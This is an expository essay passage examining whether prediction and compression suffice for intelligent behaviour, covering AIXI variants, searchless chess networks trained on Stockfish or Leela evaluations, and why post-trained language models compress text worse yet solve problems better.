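A language model that continues a conversation is in a similar position, because it conditions on its own earlier words. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses what is on the menu and then treats its guess as information about the menu. They expect the effect to be negligible when the other data reveal whatever the expert knew, as when the text includes the real menu. The effect matters when the data are ambiguous and the system can't find out more.

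Correcting the formula is easy for someone who knows the causal structure, but a network trained on raw sequences has no separate factor to delete. Ortega and colleagues' solution is to change the training. The learner acts, and at each point the expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what they would have done there. The learner's penalty depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action, while its history contains its own. This requires an expert who is available during training. With nothing but recordings, the problem remained open in 2021, and even a collection containing every possible sequence would not solve it, because the recordings don't show why the expert acted. (The limits of observational data in general are a larger subject.)

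Some theorists think that an agent should sometimes treat its own choice as evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies agents that predict their own actions and their observations with one joint model. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two identical copies of such an agent play it, each can infer from its own decision to cooperate that the other will cooperate too. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. It works for the copies because their choices really are correlated, but it doesn't justify the choice of the imitator with the boxes, which relies on a correlation that held only for the expert. A joint model must therefore correctly represent whose actions it is predicting. Wyeth and Hutter (2025),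 in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to prove that failures occur in a variant of AIXI that models actions and observations jointly.

### A planner around a compressor

AIXI avoids self-delusion because its programs take actions as inputs and predict only the observations and rewards. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) presents a working agent with this design, called MC-AIXI-CTW. Its predictor is a version of Context Tree Weighting, a compression algorithm that predicts each bit from the bits just before it. The algorithm averages over all prediction trees up to a fixed depth and gives simpler trees more weight, so it resembles a small, computable version of the Solomonoff mixture. The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, sampling possible futures from the predictor and spending more samples on actions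 that have looked good so far. This approximates expectimax without going through every future.

Veness, Ng and colleagues tested the agent on nine small tasks, including mazes, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, a three-card form of poker and a version of Pacman with limited vision. The agent started without knowing the rules. It came close to the best possible play on every task except Pacman, but it needed from 2,500 steps of experience in a maze to 500,000 in noughts and crosses and 5 million in poker. In Pacman it learned to find food, avoid walls and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

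One of the tasks, Extended Tiger, separates the planner's contribution from the compressor's. The agent faces two doors, one hiding gold (a reward of 30) and the other a tiger (a reward of −100). Listening has a reward of −1 and gives the right location 85 per cent of the time, but the agent can listen usefully only while sitting and must stand up before it can open a door. Opening a door at random gives an average reward of −35, while opening the door indicated by listening once gives an average of 10.5. Veness, Ng and colleagues ran the same compressor with a simpler planner, which tried each possible first action and then continued at random. Random continuations ignore what the agent has heard, so listening never appears to help it find the gold. The agent averaged 3.97 per step with tree search and −0.97 with the simpler planner, close to the −1 it would get by listening forever.

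In the other seven tasks, however, the two planners' averages differed by at most 0.05. Veness, Ng and colleagues suspect that these tasks were too simple to need much planning, and that learning an accurate model mattered more. A defender of the compression thesis can fairly cite those seven results. But the agent also needed some random exploration, because computing the ideal balance between exploring and earning reward was infeasible. The compressor was also too weak for real images or sound.

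A later method dispenses with simulated futures. Veness, Bellemare and colleagues (2014), in *Compress and Control*, turn any compressor into an estimator of action-values. Their agent sorts the screens it has seen into bins according to the action it took and the return that followed, and gives each bin its own compressor. To evaluate an action on a new screen, it measures how many bits the screen would add to each of that action's bins. Suppose that wins (+1) and losses (−1) have been equally common after moving up, and that the new screen adds 100 bits to the "win" bin and 102 to the "loss" bin. Two bits correspond to a factor of four, so the probability of winning is 0.8 and the action-value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In general,

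Q(s, a) = Σ z · P(z | s, a), with P(z | s, a) ∝ P(s | z, a) · P(z | a)

where z is the return. The method conditions on returns, as the Decision Transformer does, but then averages over all of them. It would value the gamble in the earlier example at 2 and the safe action at 5.

With Lempel-Ziv, the kind of compression used in gzip, the agent learned to play the Atari game Pong about as well as the built-in opponent, losing by an average of 0.09 points in games where the winner needs 21. With a stronger model called SkipCTS, it played almost perfectly. When Veness, Bellemare and colleagues instead used the same model as a simulator for tree search, their best agent lost by at least 14 points. In two other games, Freeway and Q\*bert, it did no better than random play. They think it is too early to generalise from this, but small errors in a simulator are known to compound when it predicts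 many steps ahead.

The consistency theorem shows that the estimates converge to the true action-values of a fixed policy. It does not cover the agent in the experiments, whose policy changes as it keeps choosing the action with the highest estimated value.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Can an agent reach the best possible behaviour in this way, by predicting how well it will do and improving one action at a time? Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, designed a relative of AIXI to find out. Self-AIXI has a mixture of hypotheses about the environment and a second mixture, ζ, of hypotheses about its own policy. It chooses

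arg max(a) Q_ζ(h, a)

where Q_ζ is the reward it expects after history h if it takes action a now and then behaves as ζ predicts. AIXI assumes the best possible action at every later step as well, which is why it has to search. Self-AIXI searches only one step ahead, but its choice is at least as good as what ζ expected of it. The choice then enters the history, ζ learns to predict the improved behaviour, and the next choice can build on that. In experiments with Context Tree Weighting, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equalled it in two.

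Catt and colleagues also proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, assuming the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that it would not do much worse after actions it avoids than after those it takes. They conjectured, but didn't prove, that the assumption holds except in exotic cases. Kim and Lee, whose repair is described below, credit Cole Wyeth with pointing out in 2025 that assumptions in the proof were unjustified.

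Self-prediction can go wrong when an agent starts with a false belief about its own behaviour. Suppose that in every round an agent can take a reward of 2 or enter a side room with two buttons, one giving a reward of 10 and the other nothing. The agent knows the rewards and would press the better button if it were in the room, but its self-model starts with a probability of 0.9 that it would press the other one. Entering the room then seems to be worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, so it takes the 2. Both hypotheses about its behaviour in the room predicted that it would take the 2, so its history gives no evidence for one over the other, and it underestimates itself forever. AIXI would plan both steps and enter the room. The error resembles the dogmatic prior, except that the unfounded belief is about the agent rather than the world.

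Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, repair the result by adding exploration. Their version of Self-AIXI takes a random action with a small fixed probability, so sooner or later it enters the room by accident, presses the right button and corrects its self-model. They prove, without the assumption about off-policy behaviour, that its performance eventually comes within a margin of the best possible, where the margin depends on the exploration rate. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this happens soon. With two actions and a 2 per cent chance of exploring, chance alone selects a given action 1 per cent of the time and a given series of five actions once in ten billion attempts, on average. Exploration can also be dangerous. Catt and colleagues deliberately aimed for a weaker standard, partly because, they say, agents that meet stronger ones are certain to die eventually.

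Kim and Lee's main agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. It uses a mixture of hypotheses to predict its own future returns. It occasionally explores, and otherwise picks the action with the highest predicted return. Kim and Lee prove that it too becomes nearly optimal, the first such proof in so general a setting for an agent without an environment model. This is the best result so far for reducing intelligent action to prediction, because AIQI doesn't simulate or plan.

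The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's hypotheses must include the correct one about its own returns. Those returns depend on its behaviour, which depends on its predictions, so the requirement is circular. Theorists can satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult the oracle. AIQI must also learn from its own experience. If it learned from the records of a careless player who entered the side room and usually pressed the wrong button, it would learn the value that entering the room had for that player. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way on other agents' data in cases where AIXI would succeed.

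### How much the additions matter

All four constructions needed something besides accurate prediction. Return conditioning had to use an average outcome instead of a hoped-for one, and the imitator had to distinguish its own actions from the expert's. The compressors needed a planner or a rule for choosing the action with the highest value, and the self-predicting agents had to explore.

The additions that turn a predictor into an agent can be short and still decide whether it succeeds, as in Extended Tiger, where the same compressor earned either 3.97 or −0.97 per step. A better predictor could not always make up for what was missing, since the network that gambled for 20 had already predicted the records perfectly. A defender of the compression thesis could reply that the predictor is still the main component, because choosing the largest of several numbers takes one line of code and exploration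 takes a random number generator. AIQI makes this a serious reply, but the theorems support a narrower claim than that prediction is sufficient. They support the claim that an agent with a reward, experience of its own and some willingness to explore can in principle replace long planning with predictions of how well it will do.

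## How well can a system play when it is trained only to predict expert moves and evaluations?

Chess allows a large-scale test of whether predictions can replace planning, because its rules are simple, it has far too many positions to memorise, and ratings measure playing strength. Traditional engines search through up to millions of future positions before each move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the evaluations that such a search produces, then had them play without searching.

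### Learning an engine's evaluations

Their dataset, ChessBench, starts from 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess. The chess engine Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning in each of the roughly 530 million positions, and also after every legal move in each position, with 50 milliseconds for each estimate. The 15.3 billion action-values alone would have kept one copy of Stockfish busy for 24 years. Stockfish measures advantages in hundredths of a pawn, and a formula from Lichess converts c of these into a winning chance:

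win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · c))

A one-pawn advantage therefore counts as 59 per cent and a three-pawn advantage as 75 per cent. Ruoss and colleagues divided the scale into 128 bins and trained transformers to predict the right bin. Their loss function was cross-entropy with each label spread over neighbouring bins. Plain cross-entropy, which is the code length of the labels, worked almost as well. A small network trained with it solved 80.6 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 82.0 per cent when the labels were spread. So the networks are very nearly compressors of Stockfish's evaluations.

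The main networks predict action-values. They take a position and a legal move as input, and the playing program picks the move with the highest expected value. A network can also predict state-values, the winning chances in a position with no move specified. The program then evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leaves the opponent with the worst position. In behavioural cloning, the network predicts which move Stockfish would rate best, and the program plays the most probable one. None of these programs looks beyond the position after its own move.

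### Ratings with and without search

The largest network has 270 million parameters. In blitz games (a few minutes per player) against people on Lichess, it reached an Elo rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site, its rating was only 2299. The researchers suggest three reasons for the gap. People resign lost games, while programs play on and sometimes avoid losing. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. And the network makes occasional tactical mistakes that programs exploit more reliably. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because the ratings come from online blitz or from games between engines, and nobody has tested the networks at classical time controls.

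Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between chess programs, including AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. AlphaZero, from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project built on the same method. Both have a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which estimates who will win. They normally combine the two with Monte Carlo tree search.

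| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench, 9 million parameters | none | 2025 | 88.9% |
| ChessBench, 270 million parameters | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | none | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
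| Leela, value network | none | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 (source of the labels) | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest ChessBench network nearly matched AlphaZero with search on chess puzzles, which count as solved only if every move is right. Memorization can't explain this, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the network's training data. But the network remained 412 Elo points below Stockfish, a gap at which a player should score about 9 points in 100 games.

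Puzzle scores are also an unreliable guide to playing strength. Leela's policy network and the smallest ChessBench network solved almost the same share of puzzles, but their ratings differ by 267 points. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network further on puzzles alone, it made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 rating points.

The networks play worse in unfamiliar kinds of position. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, the smallest network's rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539.

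### Which target works best

Ruoss and colleagues compared the three targets using networks of 9 million parameters and labels from a million games. The action-value network solved 83.3 per cent of the puzzles, the state-value network 77.5 and the best-move network 65.7. They attribute the differences mainly to the amount of data. A position has about 30 legal moves, so the action-value network had 1.6 billion training examples and the others about 55 million. When all three learned from 40 million examples each, the two value networks finished within 12 rating points of each other, but the best-move network was still about 250 points behind.

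Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the best-move label discards too much, because it doesn't show how good the other moves were. They expect that training on the engine's whole distribution over moves would largely close the gap, but they didn't test this. The number of bits in a single label can't fully explain the gap, because naming one of 30 moves takes at most 4.9 bits and naming one of 128 bins takes at most 7. Another possible cause is that the value-based programs run their network once for every legal move, while the best-move program runs its network once per turn. Leela's value network also beats its policy network in the table.

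### Winning positions that the network fails to win

One defect would remain even if the network predicted every label perfectly. Whenever Stockfish found a forced mate, Ruoss and colleagues recorded a winning chance of 100 per cent, no matter how many moves the mate would take. Several moves can therefore share the top value. In one game, the smallest network had a mate in three available and played a move that led to mate in five. The longer mate still wins if the network follows it through, but the network has no record of its earlier moves and may switch to a different plan each turn. The game then takes longer, small risks of error add up, and the program sometimes draws or even loses.

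The labels are all correct, but they give the value of a move for a player who will continue as Stockfish would, and the network doesn't continue that way. To remedy this in the games on Lichess, the program used Stockfish. If the network's top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluations agreed, the program played whichever of them Stockfish rated highest. The program therefore used some search, but only to finish games it was already winning.

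In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) solved the problem without using an engine during play. They trained their network to list the values of the moves and then name the one the engine had chosen. A defender of the compression thesis can fairly point out that the fix was a better choice of what to predict, although the new label also came from a search.

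### Where did the planning go?

One answer is that Stockfish did the planning in advance. Ruoss and colleagues call their method amortised planning, in which the engine searches only while labelling the training positions and the network reuses the results in new positions. They think a network trained this way is unlikely to play much better than the engine that labelled its data.

Leela's networks also learn from a search. During self-play, the search visits promising moves more often than others, and training makes the policy network predict the share of visits that each move received. The improved network then guides the next search. AlphaZero uses the same loop and needs no outside expert, but people wrote its search procedure. (What its weights contain in information terms, given that everything follows from the rules, is part of the objection about computation.)

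Another answer is that the network itself has learned to look ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of this in a Leela policy network. They selected about 22,500 difficult puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered the Leela network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran the Leela network on the original position, replacing its internal values for a single square with those from the altered position.

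The square where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Interfering with it lowered the odds of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the most sensitive other square had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 per cent. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the following move's square back to the first move's square. A simple readout of the network's internal values predicted the following move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained copy.

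This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. However, Jenner and colleagues studied only hard tactical positions and followed a single line of play in each. They didn't test whether the network compares different lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence. This look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

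In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a newer Leela network called BT4. They broke its computation into features and traced the ones that most affected each candidate move. Many features respond to recognisable patterns, such as a bishop's control of a square. On average, the two most probable moves in a position shared only 7 per cent of the features that most affected them. That looks more like assessing separate moves in parallel than like a search that compares lines one after another.

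Their detailed example also shows how unreliable the result can be. White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, a move that any program searching one move deep would find. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a different capture 35.8 per cent. Removing one of White's own pawns, which seems irrelevant to the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7 per cent. Lin and colleagues trace the error to features that give too much weight to defence.

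Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of comparable failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They calculated which move the network would make if its computation stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output didn't, even though the signs of look-ahead were still present. The late layers had shifted the choice towards safer moves. When they pushed the internal values in the opposite direction, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

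They also checked whether the training target caused the errors by running Leela's training search on the same positions. The search gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average, so a network that predicted the target accurately would have chosen the right move. The network seems to have learned a preference for safety that lowers its average loss over ordinary positions but fails in rare ones. As with AIXI's dogmatic prior, a small difference in code length can accompany serious mistakes.

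The two answers are compatible. Stockfish's or Leela's search produced the labels, and a network that has to predict them in unfamiliar positions may need to develop some look-ahead of its own. These studies examined Leela's networks, not the ChessBench ones, but Jenner and colleagues think the ChessBench network may have learned something similar because its architecture and strength are similar.

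### Predictors that outplay the people they imitate

A network can also learn from human moves, without an engine's labels. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the text of Lichess games, one character at a time. The networks received no board, no rules and no player ratings. One learned only from players rated up to 1000 and another from players rated up to 1300, yet both played at about 1500.

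This happened only when the program chose the most probable move almost every time. Zhang and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that each player supplies an equal share of the moves in every position. They prove that a perfect imitator which draws its moves at random from the predicted probabilities then has an expected score equal to the average of the players it imitates, so it cannot beat the best of them.

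Choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote. Suppose that three players each know the right move in a different third of all positions and otherwise pick at random from ten moves. Each player is right 40 per cent of the time (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1). In any given position, a perfect model of the group gives the right move a probability of 0.4 and each wrong move about 0.07. A program that always takes the most probable move is therefore right in every position, whereas one that draws moves at random from these probabilities is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same as each player.

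The vote helps only if the players make different mistakes. If most players made the same blunder, the program would regularly make it too. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less diverse data. A majority vote also can't produce a good move that none of the players would consider.

As with the two lever players, code length can't distinguish the two ways of choosing. Predicting people's moves more accurately also doesn't have to mean playing better chess. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network called Maia-3 to predict human moves from the position and the players' ratings, and it is right a record 57.1 per cent of the time. When the rating is low, a more accurate version of Maia-3 would reproduce a weak player's errors better.

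### What search still adds

In the ChessBench tournament, 400 simulations per move raised AlphaZero 478 points above its value network and Leela 440 points above its own. Schultz and colleagues measured the effect for a network of 2.7 billion parameters that predicts legal moves, their values and the positions they lead to. The search therefore didn't need a separate program that knew the rules. The network's estimated rating was 2923 without search, 2988 with 100 simulations per move and 3209 with 2,000. In Connect Four, 100 simulations were worth at least 244 points. (These chess ratings use yet another scale, on which the ChessBench program scores 2926. They also ignore thinking time, and the searching versions would be too slow for real blitz.)

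Schultz and colleagues then trained the network to predict search trees written out as text, with evaluations from Stockfish. Given a position, a depth and a number of moves to consider, it writes out a tree and then chooses a move. In one example, it first rated a queen move highest, but after writing out the replies to its top three candidates, it switched to the only winning move. Its rating rose with the size of the tree. So a predictor can carry out a search by predicting text, but it still has to do the extra computation during play.

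Better prediction has narrowed the gap as well. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, adapted the transformer to the geometry of the chessboard and trained it on games from Leela's self-play. Without search, the network reached 2347 on the ChessBench scale with a thirtieth of the computation used by the largest ChessBench network. It can even be right where a deep search is wrong. In one game, Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated its position as winning by the equivalent of seven pawns. The network gave a draw a probability of 76 per cent and the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 per cent, and the game was drawn.

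Miłosz and colleagues tried to go beyond imitation without adding search. Learning to predict a search's output is imperfect training for a player that can't search, partly because such a player reaches different positions. They therefore had a Leela network play against itself and rewarded it for results. This raised its puzzle score from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent and left its playing strength the same or slightly higher. The strongest programs still combine prediction with search. When Monroe and colleagues put their latest architecture into the full Leela engine, the engine gained more than 100 points and later beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

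A defender of the compression thesis can conclude that prediction alone produces expert play in chess, which people long regarded as a test of planning, and that learning to predict a planner can create some planning inside the predictor. They can also argue that the shortest description of Stockfish's evaluations is probably a program that searches like Stockfish, so a good enough compressor of those evaluations would have to plan.

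The critic can reply that the result depends on what the network predicts. ChessBench's labels contain a goal, since they measure the chance of winning, and they were produced by 24 years of search. Zhang and colleagues trained on the same kind of game records without those labels and got a player rated about 1500. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that learned chess from text, reached 1755 against programs on Lichess, compared with 2299 for the largest ChessBench network. These systems differ in other ways, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. But every searchless network described here with a tournament rating above 2000 learned from the output of a search. The chess results therefore show that a network trained to predict can learn much of what a planner has worked out, but they leave open whether it could have become as strong without a planner.

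## Why do post-trained language models compress text worse and yet perform better?

ChessBench's labels measured the chance of winning, so networks trained on them learned to predict and to play for a win in the same step. Developers of language models usually train a base model to predict text first, and then give it post-training, which is further training on instructions, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards that a program can check, such as for correct answers to mathematics problems. The post-trained model follows requests and solves problems more reliably than the base model, but it compresses ordinary text less well. If compression and intelligence were the same property, one could not get worse while the other improved.

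### The size of the loss

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. It paired Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, and OLMo with its own RLHF version, and measured their perplexity on nine collections of text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token, so a model with twice the perplexity needs one more bit per token. The RLHF models had higher perplexity than their base models on web pages, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers, and on news published after the models were built. They had higher perplexity even on instructions and chat transcripts, the kind of text that RLHF prepares a model to produce.

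Li and colleagues then trained both models in each pair further on text from the test collections. The RLHF models still predicted worse than the base models, so the loss is at least not easy to reverse. Overconfidence does not fully explain the loss either. One could correct overconfidence by evening out the probabilities, but that would not change how a model ranks the possible words, and the RLHF models ranked them worse too. When Li and colleagues had the models guess the last word of narrative passages, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model ranked an average of 6.2 wrong words above the right one, and its RLHF version ranked 8.6.

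The RLHF models are, however, very good at predicting their own output. While generating text, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. They also repeated phrases across answers. Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and found that the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared, on average, in 60 per cent of its answers. They call these shared passages a blueprint and think they help a model plan long answers. A base model reproduces the variety of human text, so it will sometimes pick a token that makes no sense and then build on the mistake. If each token had one chance in a thousand of ruining the answer, 39 per cent of 500-token answers would be ruined.

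More recent models also compress text worse after post-training. In *Information Capacity*, Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) score a model by subtracting a constant from the bits it saves per token, then dividing by the logarithm of the computation it uses per token. They compared three versions of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance. The base model scored 0.17633 without synthetic instruction data in its pretraining text and 0.17628 with it, while the post-trained Instruct version scored 0.15995. Since the versions share an architecture and a tokenizer, one can convert these scores back into code lengths of about 2.61 bits per token for both base models and 3.20 for Instruct, which is 22 per cent more. Instruct still compresses text to about a tenth of its original size.

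Training on instructions as ordinary text therefore barely worsened compression. Yuan and colleagues add that stronger reinforcement learning worsens it more, because recent series such as Qwen3, which went through several stages of reinforcement learning, got worse at compression by more than older ones did. This is plausible, but those series also differ in other ways, and the Seed-OSS comparison measures the effect of post-training as a whole rather than of reinforcement learning alone.

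Post-training also makes models worse at predicting what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, gave models transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability the models assigned to each person's responses. Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Over four generations of Qwen models, the base models improved, but the gap between them and the instruction-tuned versions grew from 0.02 to 0.16 standard deviations. These effects are small. Overconfidence in the tuned models can't fully explain them, because the tuned models' top choices also matched people's responses less often.

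### What a reward does to the probabilities

A short calculation shows why training on rewards has this effect. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a simplified form of the objective behind the common methods. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the base model's probability for the continuation y, q(y) the new model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training looks for the q that maximises

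Σ q(y) · r(y) − β · Σ q(y) · ln[q(y)/p(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p, which measures how far the new model has moved from the base model, and β sets the penalty for moving. To find the maximum, define

q\*(y) = p(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Substituting q\* turns the objective into β · ln Z minus β times the divergence of q from q\*. The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence is zero when q equals q\* and positive otherwise, so the best new model is q\*. It multiplies each base probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

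Suppose that four continuations occur in human text with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the base model predicts them perfectly. Only the first solves the user's problem, so it gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If β is about 0.32, then e^(1/β) is about 23.5. Multiplying each probability by e^(reward/β) gives 9.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 10.

| Model | Probabilities | Problems solved | Bits to code human text | Bits to code its own output |
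|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 40% | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Tuned | 0.94, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 94% | 3.35 | 0.41 |

The tuned model is much more useful, but it needs 1.5 more bits to encode what people write and assigns high probability to its own output, as Li and colleagues observed. In this ideal case, it still ranks the three wrong continuations correctly. A model that gave each of them a probability of 0.02 would solve as many problems but need 3.42 bits for human text, because it would no longer rank them. The guessing test suggests that real post-training loses some of this ranking information.

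The cost in the example is no accident. If r̄ is the average reward of human text, the extra code length per continuation is

log₂ Z − r̄ / (β · ln 2)

This is never negative, and it is zero only if every continuation earns the same reward. So if a base model predicts text perfectly, training it on any reward that favours some continuations over others must make it compress text worse.

The penalty for diverging from the base model does little to prevent worse compression, because it measures the divergence in the other direction. It measures the extra bits needed to code the tuned model's output with the base model's probabilities. In the example, that number can never exceed 1.32, even if the tuned model always gives the right answer. But the extra bits needed to code human text with the tuned model's probabilities have no upper limit, and already come to 7.3 when β is 0.1.

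Real base models are imperfect, so a reward can also improve prediction if it favours what people write or do. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes models that learn by reinforcement to reason before predicting the next token, and their accuracy rose steadily with more training. Binz and colleagues likewise found that Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on some of the human responses they had collected, predicted people better in experiments left out of its training. Post-trained models therefore compress text worse because of what post-training usually aims at, not because they were trained further.

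### Does the reward add ability or select it?

In the example, the base model already gave the right continuation a probability of 0.4, so a defender of the compression thesis can argue that training on prediction produced the ability and the reward only selected it. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

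Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained on checkable rewards beat their base models when given one attempt at each problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its tuned version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it solved and found a valid solution to 24 of 25. The base model also gave high probability to the tuned model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that current training of this kind makes the base model's existing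 solutions easier to sample and adds no new ones.

The tilting formula supports part of this conclusion. It multiplies the base model's probabilities, so a solution with zero probability stays at zero, and one with a probability of one in a trillion stays very unlikely at any ordinary β. But the formula does not explain why the tuned models solved fewer problems than the base models when given many attempts, because the exact optimum raises the probability of right answers on every problem, which would raise pass@k for every k.

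Nguyen and colleagues trace the decline to the training process. The model uses the same parameters for all problems, so an update that helps with one problem can make correct solutions to another less likely. Problems that the base model often solves supply most of the successful attempts and come to dominate training. When Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems with low success rates and reversed the direction of the usual divergence penalty, pass@k rose during training. The usual penalty may itself lower pass@k. In a test by Yue and colleagues, it left the success rate on the first attempt about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

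Reinforcement learning usually compares several attempts at a problem and reinforces the better ones, so a model learns nothing from the reward when a problem is so hard that every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, dealt with this by finding problems at the edge of a model's ability, training it on a few solutions written by a teacher, and then continuing with reinforcement learning. Over three rounds with five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. Their totals also imply that 38 cases that had been solvable no longer were.

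This shows that post-training can extend what a model can solve, but not that reward alone can. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solves problems its base model can't. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model already trained to reason, solved none of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, on its first attempt. Part of its improvement may come from learning to finish its answers in the form the test required.

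In the main experiment of *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch, without a teacher, and applied reinforcement learning at various points. After only 4 billion tokens of text, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on grade-school mathematics from about 2 to 18 per cent, although some runs failed at this early stage. Pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, also rose. It fell only when the model had first learned to imitate worked solutions, so Bansal and colleagues blame that step for the narrowing that others have reported. However, Yue and colleagues' mathematics models skipped the imitation step and still fell behind their base models, often when allowed more than 32 attempts. A defender of Bansal and colleagues' explanation could reply that the text used to train some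 modern base models already contains instructions and answers.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which words account for the improvement from reinforcement learning, which raised a four-billion-parameter model's success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They let the base model write the solutions but inserted the tuned model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. The inserted tokens made up about 4 per cent of the text and recovered 90 per cent of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the tuned model's usual first word, recovered 35 per cent of it. But inserting "Wait" according to a fixed rule, to imitate the tuned model's pauses for checking, cut the success rate to 4.5 per cent.

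Zhang and colleagues also tested whether it was enough to sharpen the base model's distribution, which requires no reward. They raised the probabilities of its answers to the fourth power and rescaled them, but this did not consistently improve results on the AIME problems. The example with four continuations shows how sharpening differs from training on a reward. Sharpening would raise the probability of the first continuation, the right one, from 0.4 to 0.72, but only because it is also the most probable. If the continuation with probability 0.1 were right, sharpening would reduce it to 0.003, while training on the reward would raise it to 0.72. The reward carries information about which continuations succeed that isn't in the base model's probabilities.

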